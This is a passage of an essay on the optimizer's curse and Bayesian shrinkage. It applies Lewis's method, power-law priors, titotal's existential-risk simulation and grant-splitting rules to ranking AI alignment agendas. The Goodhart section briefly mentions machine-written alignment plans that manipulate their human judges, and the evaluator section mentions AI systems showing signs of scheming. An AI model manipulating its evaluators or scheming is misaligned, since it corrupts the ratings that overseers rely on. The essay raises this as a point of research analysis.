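In *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally*, Lewis proposed a shortcut that requires judging only how much of the variation in true cost-effectiveness the estimates capture. On a logarithmic scale, this share is the squared correlation between estimates and true values, and it equals k.

Lewis applied the method to GiveWell's old estimate that bednets cost $45 per DALY averted, or 2,222 DALYs per $100,000. The base-10 logarithm of 2,222 is 3.347. Lewis guessed that GiveWell's estimates capture 90% of the variation and multiplied the logarithm by 0.9, which gives 3.012. Converting back gives 1,028 DALYs per $100,000, or $97 per DALY. If the estimates capture only 80% of the variation, the cost rises to $210 per DALY. Lewis was surprised that even a very good estimate needed such a large correction.

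But the size of the correction depends on the unit. The same steps would have given $61 per DALY if Lewis had counted DALYs per $1,000, and $31 if he had counted DALYs per dollar, which is better than the original estimate for bednets. Multiplying a logarithm by 0.9 moves it toward zero, which is the logarithm of 1, so the method treats a value of 1 in the chosen unit as the prior median. Lewis's calculation therefore assumes that a typical programme averts one DALY per $100,000.

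Lewis knew that the method needed an average for comparison, but argued that the average matters little when the estimate is far above it. GiveWell's estimate for bednets isn't far enough above it. That estimate was equivalent to averting 22 DALYs per $1,000, while DCP2's median programme averts 5. Using that median as the prior, with the same k of 0.9, changes the corrected cost from $97 to about $52 per DALY.

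The choice of unit has a much larger effect on speculative work. Lewis considered a charity trying to build a safe AI and supposed that estimates of its value capture only 10% of the variation. By Lewis's method, the estimate would have to exceed 10^25 DALYs per dollar before the charity looked better than bednets. If both options have DCP2's median as their prior, the threshold falls by more than twenty orders of magnitude to about 3,400 DALYs per dollar, which would still be an extraordinary claim.

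Lewis's suggestion for measuring k is more useful. If two teams independently estimate the same options, with errors of the same size, the correlation between the logarithms of their estimates equals k. A funder could ask two panels to assess seventy agendas and estimate k without knowing the spread or the error factor. If the true k were 0.2, the measured correlation would typically fall between about 0.1 and 0.3. Mistakes the panels shared would make the correlation too high, so the funder would shrink its estimates too little.

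### Are the priors invented?

Christian Smith, who ran GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models for most of his two and a half years there, thinks Bayesian corrections are usually unrealistic. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he accepts that they may work well for an organisation with plenty of data on past estimates and measured results. Most philanthropic funders lack such data, so they have to make up a prior. When Smith tries to estimate the chance that anyone will emulate a whole human brain in his lifetime, he gets 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, then a compromise of 1 in 1,000. He argues that treating such numbers as well-founded probabilities gives people unwarranted confidence in their decisions.

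A funder can't avoid the problem by leaving out the prior. Ranking agendas by their raw estimates gives the same order as setting k to 1 for all of them, which is right only if the true values are spread far more widely than the errors. That assumption is also invented, and less plausible than most. Karnofsky similarly argues, against people who claim to have no prior, that anyone who has seen the results of even a few of their own actions has some idea of what to expect from the next one.

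Smith doesn't want funders to rely on raw estimates either. He recommends assessing each option with several models and favouring work whose results people can observe. Shrinkage fits that advice if the funder tries a range of priors instead of defending one. In the invented example, C has the highest or second-highest posterior mean whatever the spread, while A and B each come last under some priors. The funder can learn this without knowing the true spread, but can't conclude that C is best.

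### Can one prior cover unlike causes?

Jim Buhler, commenting on titotal's post in July 2026, accepted shrinkage within global health. Most health programmes aren't extraordinarily effective, so a new one with weak evidence is probably close to the average. But Buhler saw no reason to expect a project that reduces existential risk to be close to the average health programme. The two kinds of work are so different that Buhler expected the project to be far better or far worse. Without a prior that covers both, the optimizer's curse is no reason to lower the project's estimate.

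Karnofsky had already answered a similar objection in 2011, in the comments on GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. Having looked into many ways of giving money away, Karnofsky considered "the set of all giving opportunities" an important reference class, even for sectors GiveWell hadn't examined. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) adds that a very uncertain estimate leaves the posterior close to the prior, wherever the prior is centred. A donor can therefore conclude that an option probably isn't extraordinary compared with others without knowing what the average option achieves.

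Buhler disputes this answer's assumption that the estimate is much more uncertain than the prior. Someone who expects the project to be either far better or far worse than health programmes has a very wide prior. With a spread factor of 1,000 and an error factor of 10, k is 0.9, so the estimate hardly shrinks. Buhler's view therefore fits the formula, but it is a claim about the spread, which the formula can't test.

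The objection is weaker when a funder compares only alignment agendas, because they have enough in common to make a shared prior easier to defend. If the funder still gives theoretical and practical agendas different prior medians, it should choose those medians before it sees the estimates. Otherwise it could set them to favour whichever agenda it already liked.

### Would informal judgement do better?

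Karnofsky proposed the formula but didn't recommend relying on it. In the 2011 GiveWell post, he wrote that his brain draws on many reference classes at once, and that his prior could become much less accurate if he counted only what he could name and justify. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it. He acknowledged that intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants, and that outsiders can check a formula more easily.

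In 2014 Karnofsky described how to combine different perspectives on an action's value, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion, how unusual the action is and how a person's own similar decisions have turned out. Each perspective gives an estimate with its own uncertainty. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each estimate should have a weight of one over its variance. For example, someone whose investments have paid off only a third of the time can still trust a calculation that a bet on a fair coin is worth $50, but they should doubt a calculation that gives the same value for a stake in a company they know little about.

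This is the same arithmetic as shrinkage, with the prior as one of the perspectives. If a second evaluator independently gives agenda B an estimate of 100, again with an error factor of 10, B's posterior mean under the narrower prior rises from 4.3 to 7.2, which puts it ahead of C. If the two evaluators share half of their error variance, B's mean rises only to 5.2, and C stays ahead. Karnofsky expected formal estimates of the same charity to share data and simplifications, so GiveWell preferred to look for places where a charity's account could turn out to be wrong.

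There is little evidence on whether intuition adjusts estimates better than a formula does, though in one case it may have. Lewis mentions that people informally adjusted GiveWell's $45 per DALY to something like $60. Lewis expected the formula to improve on such guesses, and got $97 from it. With DCP2's median, however, the formula gives $52, which is closer to $60 than to $97. Lewis's formula went wrong because it contained a prior that nobody had chosen deliberately. Meta's repeated experiments show that a formula can improve on raw estimates when there are data to set the prior, but Mudd and colleagues didn't compare it with the judgement of Meta's staff.

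Coverage Critic raises another problem with Karnofsky's position. If an intuition really is a prior, the person who has it should be able to draw the distribution, and then anyone can do the calculation. If they can't draw it, Smith sees no reason to call the adjustment Bayesian. A funder could test its intuitions by writing down a median and a spread before it sees any estimates, then comparing the calculated ranking with the one its staff prefer. If the staff still prefer B when the formula ranks C higher, they may know something the formula leaves out. They should be able to say whether they doubt the prior, the error factor or the estimate.

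## When extreme estimates deserve belief

Suppose an evaluator estimates that an agenda does a thousand times as much good per dollar as a typical one. The agenda may be exceptional, or the estimate may be badly wrong. Which is more likely depends on whether the true values of agendas or the errors in estimates have the heavier tail.

### Log-normal values and errors

If true values and errors are both log-normal, an estimate of E times the typical value has a posterior median of E^k times the typical value. A funder should therefore discard a larger fraction of a higher estimate. When the spread factor and the error factor are both 10, k is one half. An estimate of 100 times the typical value shrinks to 10 times, a tenth of the original, and an estimate of 10,000 times shrinks to 100 times, a hundredth of the original.

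A higher estimate still gives a higher posterior. On a logarithmic scale, the bell curves for value and error both fall off faster and faster, so an extreme estimate is more likely to come from a fairly high value combined with a fairly large error than from an extreme case of either one.

### Power-law values and log-normal errors

Now suppose true values follow a power law with tail index a, while errors stay log-normal with standard deviation s in natural logarithms. Measure values in multiples of the smallest possible value, and let t be the logarithm of the true value. The share of agendas above t is e^(−at), so the density also falls as e^(−at). Given an estimate E, the probability of each t is proportional to

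exp(−a t) × exp(−(ln E − t)²/(2s²)), for t of zero or more

Completing the square turns this product into a constant times

exp(−(t − (ln E − a s²))²/(2s²))

This is a bell curve with standard deviation s, centred a s² below the logarithm of the estimate. If E is far above the minimum, almost none of the curve falls below zero, and converting back from logarithms gives

posterior median = E × exp(−a s²)

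posterior mean = E × exp(−(a − ½) s²)

Every such estimate shrinks by the same factor, however high it is. Agendas become 10^a times as common with each tenfold drop in value, so an estimate of a million is just as likely to come from a lucky error on a lesser agenda as an estimate of a hundred thousand is. Tweedie's formula gives the same median because the logarithm of the density of estimates has a slope of −a far above the minimum.

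The table uses a tail index of 1.1, close to the 1.11 that Dickens fitted to DCP3. The last column gives roughly the lowest estimate, in multiples of the minimum, at which the formulas work well.

| Error factor | Median kept | Mean kept | Formulas work above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 75% | 7 |
| 3.16 | 23% | 45% | 43 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 4% | 34,000 |

A heavy tail therefore doesn't make high estimates believable if the errors are large. How much to discount them also depends on the tail index, which Dickens's simulations suggested could be as high as 1.8 once errors are removed. At that index, the expected true value is only 0.1% of an estimate with an error factor of 10.

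Astronomers make the same correction to the masses of galaxy clusters. Light clusters far outnumber heavy ones, so a cluster that looks heavy is often a lighter one with an overestimated mass. *Statistics Meet Systematics* (2025) traces this effect to the astronomer Arthur Eddington and notes that the correction is a simple shift when the true distribution falls exponentially. A power law falls exponentially on a logarithmic scale. *Calibrating the Planck Cluster Mass Scale with Cluster Velocity Dispersions* (2017) uses a slope of 3 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.16, which lowers the masses by about 8%. The correction is small because the error factor is only about 1.2.

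The next table compares posterior means under three priors when the error factor is 10. All values are multiples of the median agenda.

| Estimate | Log-normal, spread factor 3.16 | Log-normal, spread factor 10 | Power law, tail index 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 38 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 380 | 430 |
| 1,000,000 | 27 | 3,800 | 42,000 |

The wider log-normal prior and the power law give nearly the same result for an estimate of 10,000, but their results differ elevenfold for an estimate of a million. Seventy agendas would contain too few extreme cases to show which prior is right, so a funder can't tell how believable such a large estimate is by studying ordinary agendas.

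#### Errors that don't grow with the value

High estimates deserve more trust when the typical error stays the same size than when it grows in proportion to the true value. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) explains why for online experiments. If large true effects are much more common than large measurement errors, a very large result probably reflects a large effect. When true values follow a power law with tail exponent a and errors are normally distributed with a fixed standard deviation σ, a high estimate E should be lowered by about (a + 1)σ²/E, which shrinks toward zero as E rises.

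In a comment on *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023), Karthik Tadepalli argued that if the best health programme is ten standard deviations above average, ordinary trial noise hardly affects the estimate of its quality. Joshua Blake asked what would happen if the noise were on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli replied that averages from trials don't behave that way, which is right for a large trial that measures an effect directly. But an estimate of an alignment agenda's value multiplies several guesses, so its error grows in proportion to the value, which is the kind of noise Blake asked about.

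#### The three invented agendas again

Agenda A had an estimate of 6 times the median with an error factor of 2, B had 100 times with a factor of 10, and C had 20 times with a factor of 3.16. Under a power-law prior with a tail index of 1.1, B has the highest posterior mean, at 10, followed by C at 9.3 and A at 4.5. Ranking by posterior median instead puts C first at 4.9, then A at 3.5 and B at 2.1.

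B's narrow lead depends on the assumed minimum. The median agenda is worth 1.9 times the minimum, so B's estimate is only 188 times the minimum, far below the 34,000 times at which the simple formula works. That formula would give B a posterior mean of about 4. The full calculation gives a higher figure because it rules out values below the minimum, although some real agendas may be worth almost nothing. A funder who doesn't believe in the minimum has little reason to put B ahead of C.

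### When errors have the heavier tail

If errors have the heavier tail, a higher estimate can deserve less belief. Neyman illustrates this with trials of health treatments. The true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half of the trials and 3 in the other half, but a reader can't tell which trials are noisier.

A reader who knew the noise was 1 would expect the true effect to be half the measured one. If the noise were 3, they would expect a tenth. As the result rises from 2 to 4, the noisier kind of trial quickly becomes the more likely source. So the expected effect falls from about 0.64 at a result of 2.6 to 0.52 at 4.5, and it doesn't return to 0.64 until the result reaches about 6.4.

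Neyman then let the noise level follow a log-normal distribution, which has no upper limit. The expected effect peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and falls for larger results. No result would give the reader reason to believe that a treatment was in the top quarter.

The same thing can happen on a logarithmic scale if a few estimates contain blunders, such as the misplaced decimal point in DCP2. Suppose agendas have a spread factor of 3.16 and careful estimates have an error factor of 3.16, as in the narrow prior for agenda C. Suppose also that one estimate in twenty contains a mistake that raises its error factor to 100.

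| Estimate | Posterior mean without blunders | Posterior mean with blunders | Chance that the estimate contains a blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4% |
| 20 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 7% |
| 100 | 14 | 9.6 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 44 | 3.6 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 139 | 3.2 | over 99% |

C's estimate of 20 hardly changes, but an agenda with an estimate of 1,000 now looks worse than one with an estimate of 10. If someone checked the calculation and ruled out a blunder, the posterior for the estimate of 1,000 would rise from 3.6 to 44.

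Statisticians have studied this behaviour since Philip Dawid's work in 1973. When a prior and an observation conflict strongly enough, a Bayesian calculation may ignore whichever has the heavier tail. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi review proofs of this for many models but warn that the results don't cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use. If a funder uses bell curves for everything, the calculation will always compromise between the prior and the estimate instead of rejecting one of them.

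### Choosing the highest of very many estimates

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, studied a simple version in which a score is the sum of an option's true value and an independent error. Their example was a search through a huge number of machine-written alignment plans for the one that human judges rate highest. The same model can be used to study how the true value of the winner changes as a funder selects more strictly.

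If values and errors both follow bell curves, a very high score usually combines a high value with a favourable error. With heavy tails, one of the two usually accounts for almost all of the score. If errors have the heavier tail, the probability that it is the error approaches 1 as the score rises. In that case, stricter selection first raises the expected true value, then lowers it back to the average of all options, so picking the highest score from an enormous number of options is no better on average than picking at random.

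The technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves this for errors with tails heavier than an exponential curve, provided that true values have a sufficiently lighter tail. It also proves a converse, that strict enough selection reaches any level of true value if errors have tails lighter than any exponential curve and true values have no upper limit.

The theorem covers errors that are added to values, so it applies to multiplied errors only after taking logarithms. The logarithm of a log-normal error follows a bell curve, which has a light tail, so selection keeps working. For selection to become useless in this way, the multiplied errors would need a tail heavier than any power law. That seems extreme, but selection can lose most of its benefit with much lighter tails.

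How selective a funder can be before further selection does harm depends on how true values and errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) considered true values with an upper limit and power-law errors. They suggest that selecting more narrowly than about the top half of options may do harm when the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the true value, and more narrowly than the top 14% when the correlation is 0.99. But when true values also followed a power law and errors were very small, the harm began only around the top one in four million, which is far more selective than choosing one of seventy agendas.

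#### Errors that depend on the true value

Selection can do worse on average than a random choice when the size of the error depends on the true value, but not when errors are independent of it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors, so the expected true value of the selected option falls toward its minimum as selection becomes stricter. Alignment funders would face this problem if the weakest agendas were also the hardest to check, so that nobody could refute the most extreme estimates of their value.

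Making some estimates more accurate can make selection less effective. A commenter on Kwa and Thomas's post imagined that evaluators estimate exceptional options exactly but make large, bell-shaped errors on ordinary ones, those within one standard deviation of the average. A very high score then almost always belongs to an ordinary option with a lucky error. As the winning score rises, the winner's expected value approaches one standard deviation above the average, not the average itself as the commenter thought, but it can't go higher. If evaluators made the same large errors on exceptional options, the winner's expected value could rise without limit.

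A reviewer of the post doubted that errors are ever independent in the cases that matter most. A plan that manipulates its judges gets a high rating because of its flaws, so the error in its rating doesn't behave like random noise. The theorems are therefore more useful for showing what can go wrong than for predicting how often it will.

### titotal's ranking of threats to humanity

In June 2026, titotal applied the power-law case to estimates of existential risk and concluded that the top-ranked threat may be overestimated by a factor of tens of thousands. The simulation draws 100 threats from a power law with a density exponent of 2 (a tail index of 1), and the smallest threat has a one in ten million chance of causing human extinction. An evaluator then estimates the probability of each threat with a log-normal error factor of 100.

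In one run, the top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

titotal chose a power law because it approximately describes many natural and human dangers, including earthquakes, wildfires and deaths in wars. But, as titotal acknowledges, those data compare large and small events of one kind, while the simulation compares different kinds of threat. The error factor came from disagreement in surveys. In one, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ran from one in 100 billion to one in ten, according to titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

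#### Checking the result

The simple formula for power-law values would divide the top estimate by exp(21.2), or about 1.6 billion. The top estimate is typically around 3%, only 330,000 times the smallest threat the simulation allows, so the result would be far below that minimum.

When the calculation includes the minimum, the posterior median for that estimate is about four times the minimum. The median for a threat picked at random is twice the minimum, so ranking first is very weak evidence that a threat is large. Repeating the calculation across the range of likely top estimates gives a median overestimate of about 60,000, the same as the simulation.

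The power law has little effect on this result. If all 100 threats were equally dangerous, the highest estimate would be about 2.5 standard deviations too high, or a factor of 100,000. Spreading the true probabilities along a power law reduces that factor only to 60,000, because the errors are much larger than the differences between most of the threats.

For anyone who cares about expected deaths, the median also exaggerates the correction. The small remaining chance that the top threat is truly dangerous raises the posterior mean to about 200 times the minimum. Compared with that mean, an estimate of 3% is about 1,700 times too high. This correction is still enormous, but much smaller than the one in titotal's headline.

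#### Sensitivity tests

| Change to the simulation | Typical overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| None | about 60,000 |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 threats | about 1 million |
| Error factor of 10 or 1,000 instead of 100 | about 100 times lower or higher |
| Evaluators underestimate every threat 1,000-fold | still more than 10 |

Raising the density exponent from 2 to 4 made little difference, while lowering it to 1.5 reduced the overestimate noticeably. When titotal set every input to a value that weakens the curse, the estimate for the top threat was too low. Setting the inputs to values that strengthen it produced an overestimate of about a trillion.

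Another test split the threats into 50 "grounded" ones, with an error factor of 10, and 50 "speculative" ones, with an error factor of 100. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. titotal compares this with Ord's estimate that the existential risk from AI is 100 times that from nuclear war. Someone who thought the AI estimate was much noisier than the nuclear one could accept both of Ord's figures as raw estimates and still conclude that nuclear war was the greater risk.

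### Objections to the model

dan.pandori objected that the true threats in the simulation differ by a factor of only about 100, which seemed far too narrow for a list that includes everything from the most to the least plausible dangers. Another commenter, Clara Torres Latorre, replied that a longer list would widen the range but would also give evaluators more chances to make a huge error. A lower exponent widens the range without adding threats, as in titotal's rerun, where the overestimate was still more than a hundredfold.

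Jack_S made a stronger version of the objection, pointing out that the simulation excludes high-probability threats almost by assumption. With titotal's settings, the most dangerous of the 100 threats typically has a true probability of about one in 70,000, and the chance that any of them reaches 1% is about one in a thousand. Someone who starts with those beliefs should dismiss an estimate of 3%. But nobody has data on how the true probabilities of extinction are distributed, so the simulation doesn't justify starting with them. titotal says the power law is where the argument is most likely to fail.

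Jack_S also objected that the simulated evaluator never learns. Real evaluators can revise their estimates when AI systems show dangerous abilities or signs of scheming, and Jack_S thinks many of them identified the danger independently. Averaging four fully independent estimates, each with an error factor of 100, would reduce the error factor to 10. Based on titotal's tests, this would cut the typical overestimate from 60,000 to several hundred.

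titotal doubts that debate and further study bring people closer to the truth on questions that no experiment can settle. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, participants had money riding on persuading one another, yet few of them changed their minds. This shows that discussion didn't remove the disagreement, but not who was wrong. It also suggests that participants weren't simply copying each other, which weakens titotal's other argument that early overestimates spread through a close-knit community.

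The simulation also gives every threat its own independent error. Real errors probably overlap, because an evaluator who is too pessimistic about humanity's ability to cooperate will overestimate many threats at once. This overlap weakens the curse. The test in which evaluators underestimated every threat shows the extreme case, where all the threats share a bias. That bias changed the estimated probabilities a thousandfold but did not change which threat ranked first.

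### What cancels when funders compare alignment agendas

Because of the same cancellation, most of titotal's argument doesn't apply to a ranking of alignment agendas. If two agendas both aim to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, and the estimated probability of a takeover is 60,000 times too high, the ratio of their values is still correct.

The cancellation fails if agendas address different dangers. An error in the probability of takeover affects the estimated value of control research more than that of research on keeping AI systems from helping terrorists. The cancellation also fails when part of an agenda's value doesn't depend on catastrophe. Suppose one agenda is worth 100 units for preventing a takeover and 1 for making today's chatbots more reliable, while another is worth 200 units, all for preventing a takeover. If the true risk is a thousandth of the estimate, the first is worth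 1.1 and the second 0.2, so their order reverses.

A funder can also get the order wrong by treating a shared error as though each agenda had its own. The estimates for the invented agendas are multiples of a typical agenda, so any error in the overall size of the risk cancels out. Under the narrow log-normal prior, the agendas rank C, A, B by posterior mean. If the funder still adds an independent error factor of 10 to each estimate because the risk from AI is so uncertain, the posterior means become 2.4 for A, 3.0 for B and 2.9 for C. B moves from last to first because the extra error makes all three estimates look almost equally unreliable, which hides how much noisier B's estimate is.

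The errors specific to each agenda don't cancel, and they are large enough to cause a severe optimizer's curse even if the size of the risk is estimated correctly. With seventy agendas whose values follow a power law with a tail index of 1.1, and an error factor of 10, the highest estimate is typically about 110 times that agenda's true value and about 16 times its posterior mean.

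## From adjusted estimates to grants

Shrinkage gives a funder a posterior distribution for each agenda, but the funder still has to decide which agendas to fund and how much to give each. For the three invented agendas, the posterior means under the narrower prior were 6.2 for C, 4.4 for A and 4.3 for B. C ranks first, but its lead is small compared with the remaining uncertainty.

### How firm the ranking is

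A funder can rank agendas by posterior mean, by the chance that each is the best, or by expected rank, which is the average place an agenda would take if the true values became known. The table shows all three, assuming the remaining errors are independent.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower prior: posterior mean | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Narrower prior: chance of being best | 31% | 23% | 46% |
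| Narrower prior: expected rank | 1.94 | 2.30 | 1.76 |
| Wider prior: posterior mean | 6.4 | 38 | 19 |
| Wider prior: chance of being best | 12% | 44% | 44% |
| Wider prior: expected rank | 2.38 | 1.87 | 1.75 |

Under the narrower prior, C ranks first on every measure but is still more likely than not to be worse than at least one of the others. Under the wider prior, B has twice C's posterior mean and the same chance of being best, but a slightly worse expected rank. Expected rank counts a tiny lead the same as a thousandfold lead, so a funder who wants to do the most good should use the posterior mean.

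Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, consider another measure, the probability that an option belongs to the top group the decision maker wants to select. Under the narrower prior, A has a 39% chance of being in the top tenth of all agendas and B has a 30% chance. For the top hundredth, A's chance is 1% and B's is 4%. Although their means are almost equal, which one ranks higher depends on how exceptional an agenda the funder is looking for.

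Gu and Koenker treat ranking as one joint decision about the whole list. They illustrate this with a problem from the statistician Herbert Robbins, in which every option has a true value of either +1 or −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Someone judging a single option in isolation would call it good if its estimate is above zero, but if the whole list suggests that only about a tenth of the options are good, they should require an estimate above 1.1. Gu and Koenker also find that when true values and errors follow bell curves of similar width, an option selected for the top tenth may have only about an even chance of belonging there, even if both distributions are known perfectly.

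#### Confidence sets for ranks

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, work out which ranks are compatible with the data. In one example, they rank five areas of the United States by a measure of upward mobility between generations. Trenton comes third with a score of 0.433, behind Gordon at 0.443 and ahead of Jordan at 0.413. To find Trenton's possible ranks, they estimate the difference between Trenton and each of the other four areas, with intervals wide enough to have a 95% chance of containing all four true differences. One area is clearly better than Trenton, one is clearly worse, and the other two could be either, so Trenton's true rank is second, third or fourth.

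Rankings can remain uncertain even with larger samples. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to mathematics scores from 37 countries. The United Kingdom ranks 13th, but its true rank could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd, and twelve countries could belong in the top five.

For the invented agendas, this method can't rule out any order. B's raw estimate is almost 17 times A's, but the ratio between them is typically off by a factor of 11. Even in a test of that pair alone, the ratio would have to be about 110 to show at the usual 95% level that B is better. If both agendas had an error factor of 10, the ratio would have to be nearly 600.

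#### The value of the winner

A funder may care more about how good the chosen agenda is than about its exact rank. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) shows how to correct the winner's estimate and confidence interval for the fact that it won. Its first example is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. One site, in San Jose, raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the others showed little effect. When the US government tried the San Jose model at 12 new sites, earnings fell by an estimated $1,135, which was compatible with no effect.

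In simulations based on the JOBSTART data, the estimate for the winning site was too high about 85% of the time, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But correcting the actual San Jose result hardly changed it, so Andrews and colleagues conclude that selection alone can't explain the failed replication. Other differences between the sites must have mattered. A funder whose chosen agenda disappoints should therefore check whether the optimizer's curse is large enough to explain the shortfall before blaming it.

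The two approaches can give different impressions of similar data. A programme in Seattle helped poor families move to neighbourhoods whose estimated mobility was in the top third of the county. Mogstad and colleagues showed that a neighbourhood might be in that group only because of noise. Andrews and colleagues studied a similar selection in 50 large urban areas. The raw estimates implied that children in the chosen neighbourhoods would end up 12.25 percentiles higher in the income distribution than children in the average neighbourhood where families with housing vouchers lived. After correction, the estimated gain was 10.27 percentiles by one method and 8.19 by another. So a selection can be worth making even when the individual ranks are too uncertain to defend.

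Correcting the winner's estimate is also a different task from choosing well. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats the two separately and finds that picking the highest uncorrected estimate consistently gives the lowest *regret*, the shortfall from the best available option. This result doesn't justify ranking A, B and C by their raw estimates, because B's estimate is much noisier than the others.

### Tiers

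A funder can avoid false precision by grouping agendas into tiers and ranking one above another only when the evidence is strong enough. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) graded 97 American employers this way in *A Discrimination Report Card*, using an experiment that measured racial bias with fictitious job applications. Four grades were enough to explain nearly half of the variation between firms, while limiting the chance of ranking a random pair the wrong way round to 5%.

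Their method adds a penalty of 1 for each pair ranked in the wrong order, subtracts a reward of λ for each pair in the right order, and counts ties as zero. Ranking one option above another is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of being right exceeds 1/(1 + λ), which is 80% when λ is 0.25. No pair of the invented agendas reaches that threshold under either prior, so all three belong in one tier.

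In an appendix, Kline and colleagues also weight mistakes by their size, which matters when values have heavy tails. Under the wider prior, C is slightly more likely to be the better agenda, because B has only a 48% chance of being better. But B exceeds C by an average of 29, counting cases where it doesn't as zero, while C exceeds B by an average of 10 on the same measure. B should therefore rank higher if larger mistakes count for more.

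Tiers are useful for telling applicants and donors how much the funder knows and for deciding which agendas to examine further. The funder should still keep the posterior means, because agendas in the same tier may have expected values that differ enough to affect the size of their grants.

### Dividing the money

If each extra dollar given to an agenda did as much good as the last, a funder who wanted to maximise expected good would give everything to the agenda with the highest posterior mean. This holds even if the funder doubts that this agenda is the best, because every dollar moved to another agenda lowers the expected total. Gu and Koenker trace a version of this result to a 1950 paper by the statistician Raghu Raj Bahadur. When estimates are equally noisy, giving all the weight to the highest one beats any rule that first tests whether the options differ and splits the weight if the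 test finds no difference.

Diminishing returns are a better reason for splitting. The first million dollars may pay for a field's best researchers, and the tenth million for people who would have done nearly as well elsewhere. In a simple model, giving x dollars to an agenda does v × ln x of good, so each doubling of its budget adds the same amount. The funder doesn't know v, but the expected good is m × ln x, where m is the posterior mean of v.

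At the margin, the next dollar then adds m/x. If this is higher for one agenda than for another, the funder can do better by moving money to it. The best division makes m/x equal for all of them, which means

share of agenda i = mᵢ / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Under the narrower prior, A gets 30% of the money (4.4/14.9), B gets 29% and C gets 42%. Dividing the money in proportion to the raw estimates would have given B 79%.

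The table compares several ways to divide the money. The last two columns show how much of the budget each one wastes. A figure of 48% means the best division could have done as much good with 52% of the money.

| Rule | A | B | C | Waste if the narrower prior is right | Waste if the wider prior is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 5% | 79% | 16% | 48% | 9% |
| Posterior means, narrower prior | 30% | 29% | 42% | 0 | 21% |
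| Posterior means, wider prior | 10% | 60% | 30% | 22% | 0 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2% | 18% |
| Average of the two posterior divisions | 20% | 44% | 36% | 6% | 6% |

Which agenda ranked first depended on the spread of true values, which nobody knows well. Splitting the budget among agendas reduces the loss from assuming the wrong spread. A funder who can't choose between the two priors can average the splits calculated under each and waste only about 6% of the budget, whichever prior is right.

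#### Small budgets and existing funding

The logarithm makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, so the rule gives some money even to a very weak agenda. But agendas usually have some money already. Suppose A, B and C each have $2 million, and the posterior means describe the value of the next dollar. The rule then applies to each agenda's total budget, which is the $2 million plus any new grant.

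A funder with $10 million to add would give C 47%, A 28% and B 26%, close to the simple shares. But the first $800,000 should all go to C, because up to that point another dollar does more good there than in A. B gets nothing until the funder has about $1 million. A small donor should therefore concentrate on one or two agendas, while a donor as large as Coefficient Giving will run into diminishing returns and has to spread its money more widely.

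Larger agendas can also absorb more money before their returns fall. If C already had $20 million and the other two still had $2 million each, C would receive 98% of the same $10 million. This result depends heavily on the logarithmic model, which implies that a $2 million grant halves the value of the next dollar in a $2 million agenda but lowers it by only 9% in a $20 million one.

#### Agendas that might do harm

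A logarithmic rule cannot handle negative values. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a forum post, argues that evaluators should consider the risk that an agenda's success would make things worse, and cites four earlier posts warning about harm from interpretability research. A funder can include this risk in the posterior means before calculating the shares, and should give nothing to an agenda whose mean falls below zero. For example, if B has a 20% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good, its posterior mean falls by 40%, from 4.3 to 2.6.

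### Applicants who know the formula

The calculations so far assume that evaluators make honest mistakes. Once applicants know that a formula determines their grants, they have a reason to inflate their estimates. Multiplying an estimate by g multiplies the posterior mean by g^k, where k is the retention weight. Under the narrower prior, a tenfold exaggeration multiplies A's posterior mean by 5.4, C's by 3.2 and B's by only 1.6. Shrinkage therefore protects best against exaggeration in the estimates the funder already trusts least.

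The applicant for B would do better to exaggerate the estimate's reliability than the estimate itself. If the funder accepted an error factor of 3.16 instead of 10, B's posterior mean would rise from 4.3 to 13.9, and its share of the money from 29% to 57%. Getting the same result by inflating the estimate would mean multiplying it by 370, and somebody would probably notice that. A narrower uncertainty range is harder to challenge, and many applicants may sincerely believe in it.

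A funder should therefore never let applicants choose their own error factors. It can set one for each type of work, based on its own past errors or on the disagreement between independent evaluators. It can also ask applicants for checkable facts, such as costs, staff and earlier results, and estimate the value itself. Exaggeration changes the ranking even if all three applicants exaggerate tenfold, because the more reliable estimates shrink less. A's posterior mean rises to about 24, C's to about 20 and B's to about 7, which puts A first. The funder could divide every estimate by ten, but that would penalise honest applicants, who would then learn to exaggerate too.

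### Paying for a trial first

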